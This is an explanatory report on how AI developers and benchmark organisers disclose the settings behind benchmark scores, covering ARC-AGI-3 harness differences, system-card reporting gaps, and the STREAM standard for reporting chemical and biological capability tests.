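ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games for two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

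| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

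The Standard harness's headline score comes from the max effort setting, and the Adapter's comes from high. When both use the same setting, the gap between their scores is smallest at max and largest at low.

The Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so a larger budget does not explain the gap. When the model solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. A model that keeps its reasoning has less to work out again on each turn, which may also be why extra effort helped so much more in the Standard harness. This does not explain why the Standard score was higher with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so that reversal and the small differences among the six Adapter scores could be due to chance.

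ARC Prize treats the Standard score as its "apples-to-apples" comparison across providers. The Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness used for each.

The name of the harness is easily dropped when a score is quoted. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a score of 99.9% without naming the harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

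Even two Standard scores may come from different prompts. In its official prompt in March 2026, ARC Prize told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. By late September, ARC Prize had added an invitation to include anything the model wanted to carry forward. If ARC Prize made this change after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the new wording could account for some of the rise from 7.8%.

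### The effect of one sentence

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) used an artificial task to measure how dropping part of a conversation affects a model's accuracy. OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna played 200 short episodes in which it was shown a fact early on and later had to choose it from ten options. With the full conversation available, it was always right. When the harness had dropped the turn containing the fact, it was right 7.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

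Adding the sentence raised this to 28.5%. The model wrote the fact into its notes in 21.5% of the episodes and answered correctly in all of them. In the rest, it was right about as often as it would have been by guessing. The 21-point difference over the same 200 episodes is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one model and one artificial task.

When the model could look the fact up again, it scored 100% even in the harness that dropped old turns. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, tested without the added sentence, showed the same contrast, succeeding 200 times out of 200 when it could look the fact up and never when it could not. This suggests that a harness's memory matters less in programming tasks where the agent can reopen a file, and more in games where it has to remember what it discovered.

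Lencevicius also changed the Standard harness into the Provider Adapter step by step, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries raised the score in all four games. Removing the invitation then lowered the score by 27 points on average, and sending back the model's reasoning added about 36.

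These effect sizes are uncertain, because each average uses only one counted run per game, and two runs of the same setup on one game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also replaced one run after raising the limit on summary length. With the original run, removing the invitation would have lowered the score by 13 points instead of 27. He chose the games partly because the two harnesses had already given very different scores on them, so the gap may be smaller on other games. The benefit of summaries is the best-supported result, since they raised scores on every game.

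### Shared or tuned harnesses

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it planned to publish official scores for models using no harness beyond a common prompt and interface. It wanted to measure the models' general ability and exclude the human ingenuity that goes into a custom harness. Its human players had also started without preparation or tools.

OpenAI objects to harnesses that delete a model's private reasoning during a conversation, because its models are trained to keep that reasoning throughout and users of ChatGPT or Codex do not encounter such deletion. OpenAI therefore recommends its own production settings for comparisons too.

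Treating models identically can also be hard. The Decoder reports that it is unresolved whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, responded that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every API user, if the settings and cost are clearly reported. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings.

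Chollet's rule deals with overfitting, but part of any difference between two models may still come from their providers' software. Running both models in each of several harnesses would help separate the two. If both gain 20 points from the same change of harness, the gain probably comes from the software, while a gain for only one suggests that the change suits that model.

An evaluator could give every model the same harness and still include aids such as summaries and note-taking. In Lencevicius's test, summaries and an invitation to take notes brought Gemini's score to 63.1 points without any provider-specific replay of reasoning, compared with 71.8 in the Adapter. Such a harness would still disadvantage models that depend heavily on retained reasoning, but probably by less than ARC Prize's Standard harness does. OpenAI considers a separate harness for every task and system ideal in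 principle for drawing out a system's best performance, but impractical, and asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex.

More elaborate harnesses make it even harder to attribute a score to the model alone. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The harness comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which reports scores within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses on the public games, with a token cost 4.2 to 5.8 times lower. Reporting only the scores would leave out most of that engineering gain.

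### Disclosing the tuning

To judge how much tuning contributed to a score, a reader needs five pieces of information:

- **The prompt.** The report should give the full wording, including the system prompt, because a single sentence can change the result.
- **The harness version.** This includes its settings and any local changes. Lencevicius identifies the exact version of ARC Prize's code and states that he added 18 patches.
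- **The tasks used for tuning.** These include tasks whose transcripts the evaluators read, even if they never ran a new prompt on them. The report should say whether any of them count towards the score.
- **The effort spent.** The number of setups tried matters as much as the staff time and money. Lencevicius lists all 21 of his ARC-AGI-3 runs, of which 16 count, and puts the cost of model calls for the whole study at $750. OpenAI describes the two settings it changed for GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say how many other changes it tried.
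- **The treatment of rival models.** If they did not get the same opportunity for tuning, the report should say so and give the developer's own model a score in the common setup as well.

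## What system cards disclose about headline benchmark scores

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The capabilities chapter opens with a 14-row table, which includes a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the table lists 56% for Fable 5.1 and 61% for Mythos 5.1.

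The conditions behind these numbers are spread over several places. According to a note under the table, the scores are by default averages over five trials, with default sampling settings, adaptive thinking (the model decides how long to reason) at max effort, and a context window of at most 1 million tokens. Sections on the individual benchmarks add details or override these defaults. The list of websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam is in an appendix, and the settings for the older Claude models in the table are in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5.

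These defaults describe average performance. Anthropic's "high compute" scores of 2025, by contrast, came from a selector that chose among several attempts.

### The settings behind four scores

The table below covers four benchmarks from the September card. SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0 contain programming and command-line tasks. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering and research tasks on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. ArXivMath has 49 questions drawn from the abstracts of new mathematics papers.

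A reader assigned these marks, not Anthropic. "Stated" means the card gives the setting. "Partly stated" means the card leaves out something needed to reproduce the setting. "Not found" means the setting is in neither the benchmark's own section nor the general notes.

| | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Stated: 5 | Stated: 10 for Mythos 5.1, 15 for Fable 5.1 | Stated: 5 | Stated: 4 |
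| Aggregation rule | Stated: average | Stated: average | Stated: average | Stated: average |
| Token or time limit | Partly stated: context window only | Partly stated: longer timeouts than in earlier versions, no values | Not found | Partly stated: context window only |
| Reasoning effort | Stated: max | Stated: max | Stated: max | Stated: max |
| Harness | Not found | Partly stated: Claude Code in "bare" mode, no version | Partly stated: the benchmark developer's own, no version | Partly stated: with and without tools, which are not named |
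| Prompt changes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Reruns or exclusions | Not found | Not found | Partly stated: one task lacks a result for at least one model | Not found |
| Source of rivals' scores | Partly stated: a developer's card or a leaderboard | Stated: public leaderboard | Stated: the benchmark's developer ran every model | Stated: public leaderboard |

Anthropic reports the number of attempts, the averaging rule and the reasoning effort for all four scores. An engineer can look up these settings in a configuration file. Prompt changes and reruns, which somebody has to record as they happen, are almost never reported. Where they are marked "not found", Anthropic may have had none to report.

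### A well-documented score

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, averaged over 990 runs (15 on each of the 66 tasks). It ran the model in Claude Code, its command-line coding agent, using bare mode and maximum effort. An outside evaluator could come close to repeating the result with the same setup.

Anyone trying to repeat the scores would still have to guess the version of Claude Code, the rule for attempts that crashed and the service that hosted the task environments. Anthropic warns that the choice of hosting service may still affect a few tasks, though it expects a much smaller effect than in earlier versions of the benchmark. Only the vetted organisations with access to Mythos 5.1 could try to repeat its 60.9% score.

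As an outside check, Anthropic cites scores from the public leaderboard, which also used Claude Code and ran five trials. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 51.8% and Claude Fable 5 at 44.5%, while Anthropic's own runs gave 52.3% and 42.0%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and Fable 5 scored higher on the leaderboard. This is good evidence that Anthropic's setup did not favour its older models. The evidence is weaker for Fable 5.1, because the section cites no leaderboard score for it.

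The section on Terminal-Bench 4.0 omits the share of attempts in which safeguards stopped the model, though Anthropic gave this figure for Fable 5 in June. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so safeguard interventions are the obvious explanation for the 5-point gap between them, but readers can't tell how many attempts these interventions affected or whether another model finished the work.

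The published uncertainty also needs care. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for every model. If all N attempts were independent, the standard error of a success rate p would be

√(p(1 − p) / N).

This gives √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990), or 1.6 points, for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which had 660 attempts. The match suggests that Anthropic used this formula or an equivalent one. But 15 attempts at one task are not 15 independent pieces of evidence about the model's general ability, because a task that is easy for the model is easy on every attempt.

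On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% over 700 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because a given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The reported standard errors evidently include that uncertainty.

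If Fable 5.1 solved half of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 22% of the time, its average would be 56%, with a standard error of a little over 4 points after allowing for the choice of tasks. A standard error that covered only variation between runs would be smaller. It would be adequate for judging whether a rerun on the same 66 tasks would give a similar score, but would understate the uncertainty about how the model would do on 66 new tasks of the same kind.

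### A thinly documented score

In the section on SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic describes the tasks in one sentence and says the 81.2% score is an average over five trials. It gives the effort level and sampling settings in the general note. Anthropic states the number of problems for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, but not for SWE-bench Pro.

Anthropic's description omits the harness and task limit, which could make a real difference to the score. McFadyen and colleagues found that evaluators cap attempts on this benchmark at between 50 and 250 turns, so two outside laboratories could choose opposite extremes and both be following the description. If one of them measured 76%, nobody could tell whether the shortfall came from the limit, the harness, a different prompt or chance.

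The section also gives no standard error. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 1.2 points and Opus 5 by 2. Those leads might be reliable, since the new score is based on five trials, but the reader can't check.

The gap to the listed rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, is far larger, at 16.6 points. Some of that gap could come from a different harness or a tighter limit, and the card gives no way to estimate how much. Only an unusually poor setup would produce a gap that large between equal models, so the ranking of the two models is more believable than the size of the gap.

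### Departures from the default

A model's highest score can come at a setting below "max effort". On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks from the company Cognition, Fable 5.1 does worse above medium effort because it makes more small edits outside the task, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. The grader fails a patch for any such edit, even a helpful one. On the Extended version of FrontierCode 1.1, Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort and 64.9% for Fable 5 at "xhigh". On the Main version, the figures are 50.9% and 53.5%.

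Each model's headline score therefore comes from the effort level where it did best, which is a mild form of best-run selection. But Anthropic treated both models the same way and also plots the results at the other effort levels, so readers can see how this choice affected the scores. The two headline percentages alone don't show that Fable 5 needed a higher setting to get its extra 1.3 points. Fable 5.1 also cost less per task than Fable 5 at the same effort level, by about half at the three lower levels and about 30% at the two higher ones.

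The FrontierCode section also describes prompt tuning that Anthropic tried but excluded from its published scores, which is rarely documented. Anthropic tested an instruction to be brief and to avoid unnecessary comments and documentation. The instruction reduced edits outside the task, but Anthropic published the scores from the unchanged official prompt. Keeping the instruction would have meant tuning the prompt on the same tasks used for scoring.

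On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 averaged 67.4% over five trials. Anthropic read transcripts of failed attempts and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected, for instance because the model's code checked its inputs more strictly than the reference solution did. Anthropic did not adjust the score or say how many tasks were affected. Because it reviewed only failed attempts, it would have missed any bad solutions that the tests had passed.

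CritPT-Corrected is Anthropic's internal version of CritPt, a benchmark of 71 theoretical physics problems. Experts rewrote the statements of 31 problems to fix ambiguities, missing information or typos. Anthropic averaged 16 attempts per problem and had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers with the reference solutions. The corrections should make the test fairer, but they also mean its scores can't be compared with scores on the public version.

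The number of agents can also change a headline score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In a table of June 2026 scores compiled by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents work together. The table lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% without giving the number of agents. Mythos 5 leads by 3.6 points with its single-agent score or 8.9 with its multi-agent score. According to Agentpedia, a third-party guide to the models, Anthropic tested several multi-agent harnesses and got the highest score from the one that runs subagents in parallel with the main agent. The 93.3% is useful to someone who plans to build such a system, but less useful for comparison with a single agent.

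### Where rivals' scores come from

A developer rarely has as much control over a competitor's model as over its own, and running it costs money. Anthropic takes most of its competitors' scores from the competitors themselves or from public leaderboards, though it runs some of the tests itself. The September table has a score for GPT-5.6 Sol in eight of its 14 rows and a dash in the other six. A dash marks a missing score, not a failing one, presumably because Anthropic had no suitable figure to copy.

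The cleanest comparisons in the card come from outside companies that tested every model themselves. Proximal, which makes FrontierSWE v2, ran all the models at max effort in its own harness, with five trials per task. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran all the models on CursorBench in its product's harness and reported 73.4% for Fable 5.1 and 67.2% for Sol, both at max effort. Cursor also reported that Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% and cost $3.53 per task, while Sol at max effort cost $5.69 per task.

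On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code, while the leaderboard's 37.3% score for Sol came from running it in OpenAI's Codex CLI at maximum effort. Because each model used its own developer's harness, this is what OpenAI's playbook calls a system-to-system comparison, and Fable 5.1's 18.5-point lead over Sol is partly due to the harnesses. Anthropic believes that the latest version of the benchmark reduces the harness's influence by allowing more time and memory. Fable 5.1 also beats Sol in tests where both use the same harness, but the margin varies too much to determine how much of the 18.5 points is due to the model.

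For ArXivMath, Anthropic ran its own model and took the rivals' scores from MathArena, which maintains the benchmark. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.73% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 65.99%. These scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest, because four runs of 49 problems produce only 196 answers. Mythos 5.1 got 179 of them right, and Sol's percentage corresponds to 170 out of 196, nine fewer.

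Gemini's percentage doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 196, but it fits 97 out of 147, which would mean three runs instead of four. The number of runs hardly matters to a gap of 25 points, though checking the decimals this way can sometimes recover a setting that a table leaves out. A more serious concern is that the questions come from abstracts posted in June 2026, the same month as Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic did not check whether the training data included them.

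People who copy a rival's score can easily lose track of where it came from. The 83.4% that R&D World lists for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 "with Codex CLI" almost certainly comes from Anthropic's own run, reported in its June card, but R&D World names OpenAI's launch materials as its source for that model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's guide to the same card, states that Anthropic did not rerun its competitors' models. That is the card's general rule, but Anthropic did run GPT-5.5 for this score.

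Outside tests of Anthropic's models need the same scrutiny. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators had to decide how to handle requests that Fable 5 blocked. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the product with its refusals and its substitute model. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with another model's work. Citing a public leaderboard as the source of a score is therefore incomplete without the leaderboard's rule for blocked requests and model substitutions.

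### One model, several published scores

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, reproduces the main table from the model's system card and lists Opus 4.8 at 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 at 78.2%. Twelve days later, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. The wiki is a weak source, but its other scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 match R&D World's table wherever the two overlap, and R&D World describes the newer Opus 4.8 figures as updated.

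The model name and benchmark version were the same in both cards, but Anthropic's setup, at least, had changed. By June it included the new harness and the larger memory allowance described earlier, which probably account for much of the 8.1-point rise in Opus 4.8's score. That rise is larger than Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 in the June card. A reader who compared the Opus score from the May card with the Mythos score from the June card would have seen a lead of 13.4 points, most of it an artefact of mixing the two cards.

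The lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8 also shrank, from 3.6 points in May's figures to 0.7 in June's. Both sets of figures may be correct for their respective setups.

Anthropic's 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 gives the model a rating of 1,853 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work that produces ratings rather than percentages. Three weeks later, Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gave ratings of 1,735 for Fable 5.1 and 1,846 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is well ahead on the later figures, but slightly behind if its rating is compared with the one in Fable 5.1's own card. The scale may have been recalculated, the effort setting may differ, or Business Today may have made an error. The article doesn't give enough information to tell which.

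Comparisons within one table are more reliable than comparisons between tables, but not completely reliable. The September table reports 57.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools in a single column for "Fable 5/Mythos 5". R&D World's table, drawn from the June card, gives 59.0% for Mythos 5 and no score for Fable 5. Because the September column covers both models, the 57.8% could come from a new run of Mythos 5 or from Fable 5.

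### Corrections in the changelogs

Some Anthropic cards open with a changelog, a dated list of corrections. Three entries from June 2026 concern the conditions of a test and not its result:

- On 3 June, six days after publication, Anthropic corrected the description of one capability test in the Opus 4.8 card from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".
- On 11 June, two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the model runs a vending-machine business. The card had given it as max, and the right level was high.
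- On the same day it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of that card.

The first matters most to anyone who wanted to repeat the test. With a cap of 1 million tokens, they would have cut off every attempt that needed more and might have concluded that Anthropic's score was too high.

The error may have come from confusing the budget for the whole task with the model's context window of 1 million tokens, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

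The Vending-Bench entry would have led readers to choose a more expensive setting with a worse result. It also changes what readers can infer about the model, since Fable 5 did best below its maximum effort, as Fable 5.1 later did on FrontierCode. The mislabelled figures mixed up the version with extra safeguards and the one without them.

Errors in a test's description are harder to catch than a wrong score, which can be found by repeating the test as described. If the description is wrong, anyone following it runs a different test, and an accurate score looks like one that failed to replicate. These three errors came to light within days at a company that publishes its corrections. It is unknown how many remain in this or any other developer's documents.

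Launch posts can change after publication too, as OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra did, so anyone citing a score or setting should record the document's date as well as its title.

### From the card to the headline

Developers differ in how much they publish about their tests. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with Anthropic's 150 pages, but complained that both companies described some tests without giving the results.

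A system card's length is at best a rough guide to how much it discloses about benchmark scores, because it depends on how many subjects the card covers. Much of Anthropic's September card, for example, deals with safety and the model's welfare. A short card that gives the harness, limits and number of attempts for each score would be more useful to benchmark readers than a long one that omits them.

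Most people see the scores in a launch post or a news story, which describes even less of the setup. Business Today reported that Opus 5.5 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 66.4% to 57.9%, and described the difference as "8.5% higher efficiency". The benchmark measures the share of tasks solved, so the lead was 8.5 percentage points in success rate. The article did not give the harness, effort level or number of attempts for either model.

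Anthropic released the next pair of models on 9 November 2026, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* relayed several of the scores, and three of them are easy to misread next to the September card:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1, September card | Fable 5.2, as reported in November | Source of confusion |
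|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 63.6% (1.1 Extended), 50.9% (1.1 Main) | 49.1% (2.0) | The version changed, so the lower number is no sign of decline |
| OSWorld | 77.9% partial, 41.7% strict (2.0) | 89.3% (2.1) | The version changed, and the article doesn't name the scoring rule |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 0.57 | 69.9% | The score is an average of partial marks, not a share of tasks solved |

On OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1's score differs by 36 points depending on which of two scoring rules is used. The Indian Express attributes the November figures to Anthropic's own evaluations, whereas the September score on FrontierSWE v2 came from Proximal. If Anthropic ran the newer test itself, part of the rise from 0.57 to 0.699 might come from a change of harness.

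thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 hands over to Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards require it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The small gap suggests that handovers barely lowered Fable 5.2's score, but readers would need to know how many attempts Opus 4.8 finished to tell how much of the 74.6% reflects Fable 5.2's own work.

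## What system cards disclose about tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the usual commercial incentive to elicit a high score. Developers use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a low score supports releasing the model without extra safeguards. If evaluators allow too few attempts, stop the model too soon or leave out a useful tool, the model looks safer than it is.

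### When a low score supports release

Many of these tests are meant to rule out a capability. Evaluators choose a test that should be easier than the real activity, and if the model does badly, they conclude that it lacks the capability.

Suppose the 100 problems in the earlier example tested knowledge needed for a weapon, and the developer treated any score below 60% as ruling the capability out. The model averages 48% with one attempt per problem and counts as safe, but it scores 79% with ten attempts and credit for any success. Developers therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score when they set a threshold.

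In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it did not use a custom scaffold designed to improve scores on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. The same disclosure would reassure readers of a commercial benchmark that the score was not inflated, but for a hacking test it leaves open how much better an attacker with a purpose-built scaffold would do.

The card also includes a case where poor performance counted towards a lower risk rating. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic still judged it the weaker model and below CB-2, partly because of a few experiments in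 which a model had to run a 24-hour protein-design campaign by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work.

Those are only three runs. A different prompt or harness might have stopped the checking loops, and Anthropic's account of the experiments does not mention looking for one. Anthropic did see the same habit in other tasks, and its judgement did not lead it to drop any of the protections it already applied to Claude Opus 4.8. It also says that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. That difficulty would hold back an attacker, but it also makes evaluators more likely to underestimate a model.

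In September, Anthropic again placed a model below CB-2 partly because of its weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 had not improved on several failings that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. When a rating depends on a weakness, readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried to overcome it.

### Maximum and mean

For a dangerous capability, one success may be enough, whereas someone who uses a model for work cares how often it succeeds because every failure wastes time. If a model answers a hazardous question completely and correctly in 1 of 20 attempts, its mean score is 5%, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

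In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the mean and maximum to be the most informative results in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour. The maximum usually shows the most concerning output and may indicate what the model could achieve with better scaffolding.

The maximum score across repeated attempts matters more when an attacker can recognise the best answer. A hacker can usually tell which exploit worked, but testing a laboratory protocol may take weeks and skilled staff, so a novice with 19 wrong protocols and one right one has gained little. The mean score better predicts what that novice would achieve, while an expert who can spot the errors may get closer to the maximum.

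A low maximum is also stronger evidence of safety than a low mean, because a set of scores with a low mean can include one excellent plan. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on demanding biology scenarios, and graders scored their reports. No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages thezvi quotes from the November 2026 card. More teams or more time might still have produced a better plan.

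A maximum should be reported with the number of attempts, and a total number of successes doesn't show how they were distributed. ExploitBench asks models to write working attacks for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per vulnerability under each of two conditions, or 410 attempts in all. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits (24%) and Mythos 5 produced 132 (32%). Opus 5's successes could have come from anywhere between 10 and 41 vulnerabilities. The ExploitBench section doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities each model exploited at least once, which would matter more than the success rate to an attacker who can retry.

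### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for a complete description of a weak test.

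Four of the criteria cover most of the choices described in earlier sections:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.iii: elicitation | How evaluators prompted the model; the sampling strategy, such as best-of-n; any tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning | The prompt design process, with examples if possible; limits on time or tokens; sampling settings such as temperature; the data for any fine-tuning |
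| 4.i: scores | The most suitable summary statistic, such as the mean or maximum | The figure in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, with a reason for choosing that statistic |
| 4.ii: uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as the standard error | The number of runs, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
| 4.iii: other conditions | Results under major variations in the test conditions, or a statement that there were none | Clearly presented statistics for each variation, or a reason for not testing any |

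The scoring rubric in the appendix differs from the main text on criterion 4.iii. For full credit, it also requires developers to confirm whether the published score is the highest they obtained under any condition. This is one of the most useful disclosures about a safety test because it would show whether a more worrying result exists. The rubric also covers whether developers checked the training data for the benchmark's questions.

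STREAM's criterion 4.ii excuses developers from stating the number of runs when a label such as "best-of-n" implies it. But "best-of-5" gives only the number of answers per question, not how many times the evaluator repeated the whole procedure.

More runs also can't make up for a small set of tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, so even after hundreds of runs, the score would depend heavily on which results they supplied. OpenAI labels the test "exploratory", which at least warns readers not to rely on it too much.

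### STREAM's best-of-5 example

STREAM includes sample passages of good reporting. The passage for criterion 3.iii describes an invented evaluation in which the evaluators generated five answers to each question and counted only the highest-scoring one. Finding that answer requires grading all five with the answer key or rubric, so the result is pass@5 on questions with a right or wrong answer.

In the invented example, the evaluators also generated up to three more answers, using differently worded prompts, for questions with low initial scores. If they counted the best of all eight answers, the label "best-of-5" would understate the number of tries. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would solve such a question 83% of the time with eight attempts, compared with 67% with five.

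Using the answer key can be reasonable in a safety test, because the score estimates the most that an attacker who recognises good answers could get, but it overstates what a novice would get from the same five answers.

Another sample passage shows how such choices can change a safety conclusion. An invented model scores 47.3% as the mean of five runs, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with the same scaffolding, longer limits and best-of-5. Under the 60% rule-out threshold that STREAM uses as an example elsewhere, only the first two results would rule out the capability. The third result used both longer limits and best-of-5, so readers couldn't tell which was responsible for the 11-point increase over the second.

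Run counts are easy to get wrong, even in a model answer. The 47.3% figure is based on ten runs in one sample passage and five in another.

### The audit of three 2025 reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applies the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. The three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed available at the time.

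Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the evaluations, and one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to resolve disagreements, settling a few by majority vote. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

The audit counts 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it merges alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, and at least one fully met eight. No single test came close to that combined total:

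| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 applicable |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 applicable |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 applicable |

The reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

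None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues name three of these: example questions, detailed elicitation conditions, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion about risk. To meet a criterion even partly, a report had to include every item in the minimum, so one that described its prompts and tools but left out its sampling strategy would still fail the elicitation criterion. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports give some basic information.

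Three people who had all helped write the standard made these judgements, and they looked only at reports from one short period and on a single field of risk. The finding that no report gave full elicitation details is still informative, because the audit deliberately chose companies that disclosed more than most.

In 2026, system cards could still omit what result would change their conclusions. While thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, he finds it unclear what higher number would have led to the opposite decision. Without that number, readers can't judge how close a better-elicited score would have come to changing the decision.

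### One virology test in two formats

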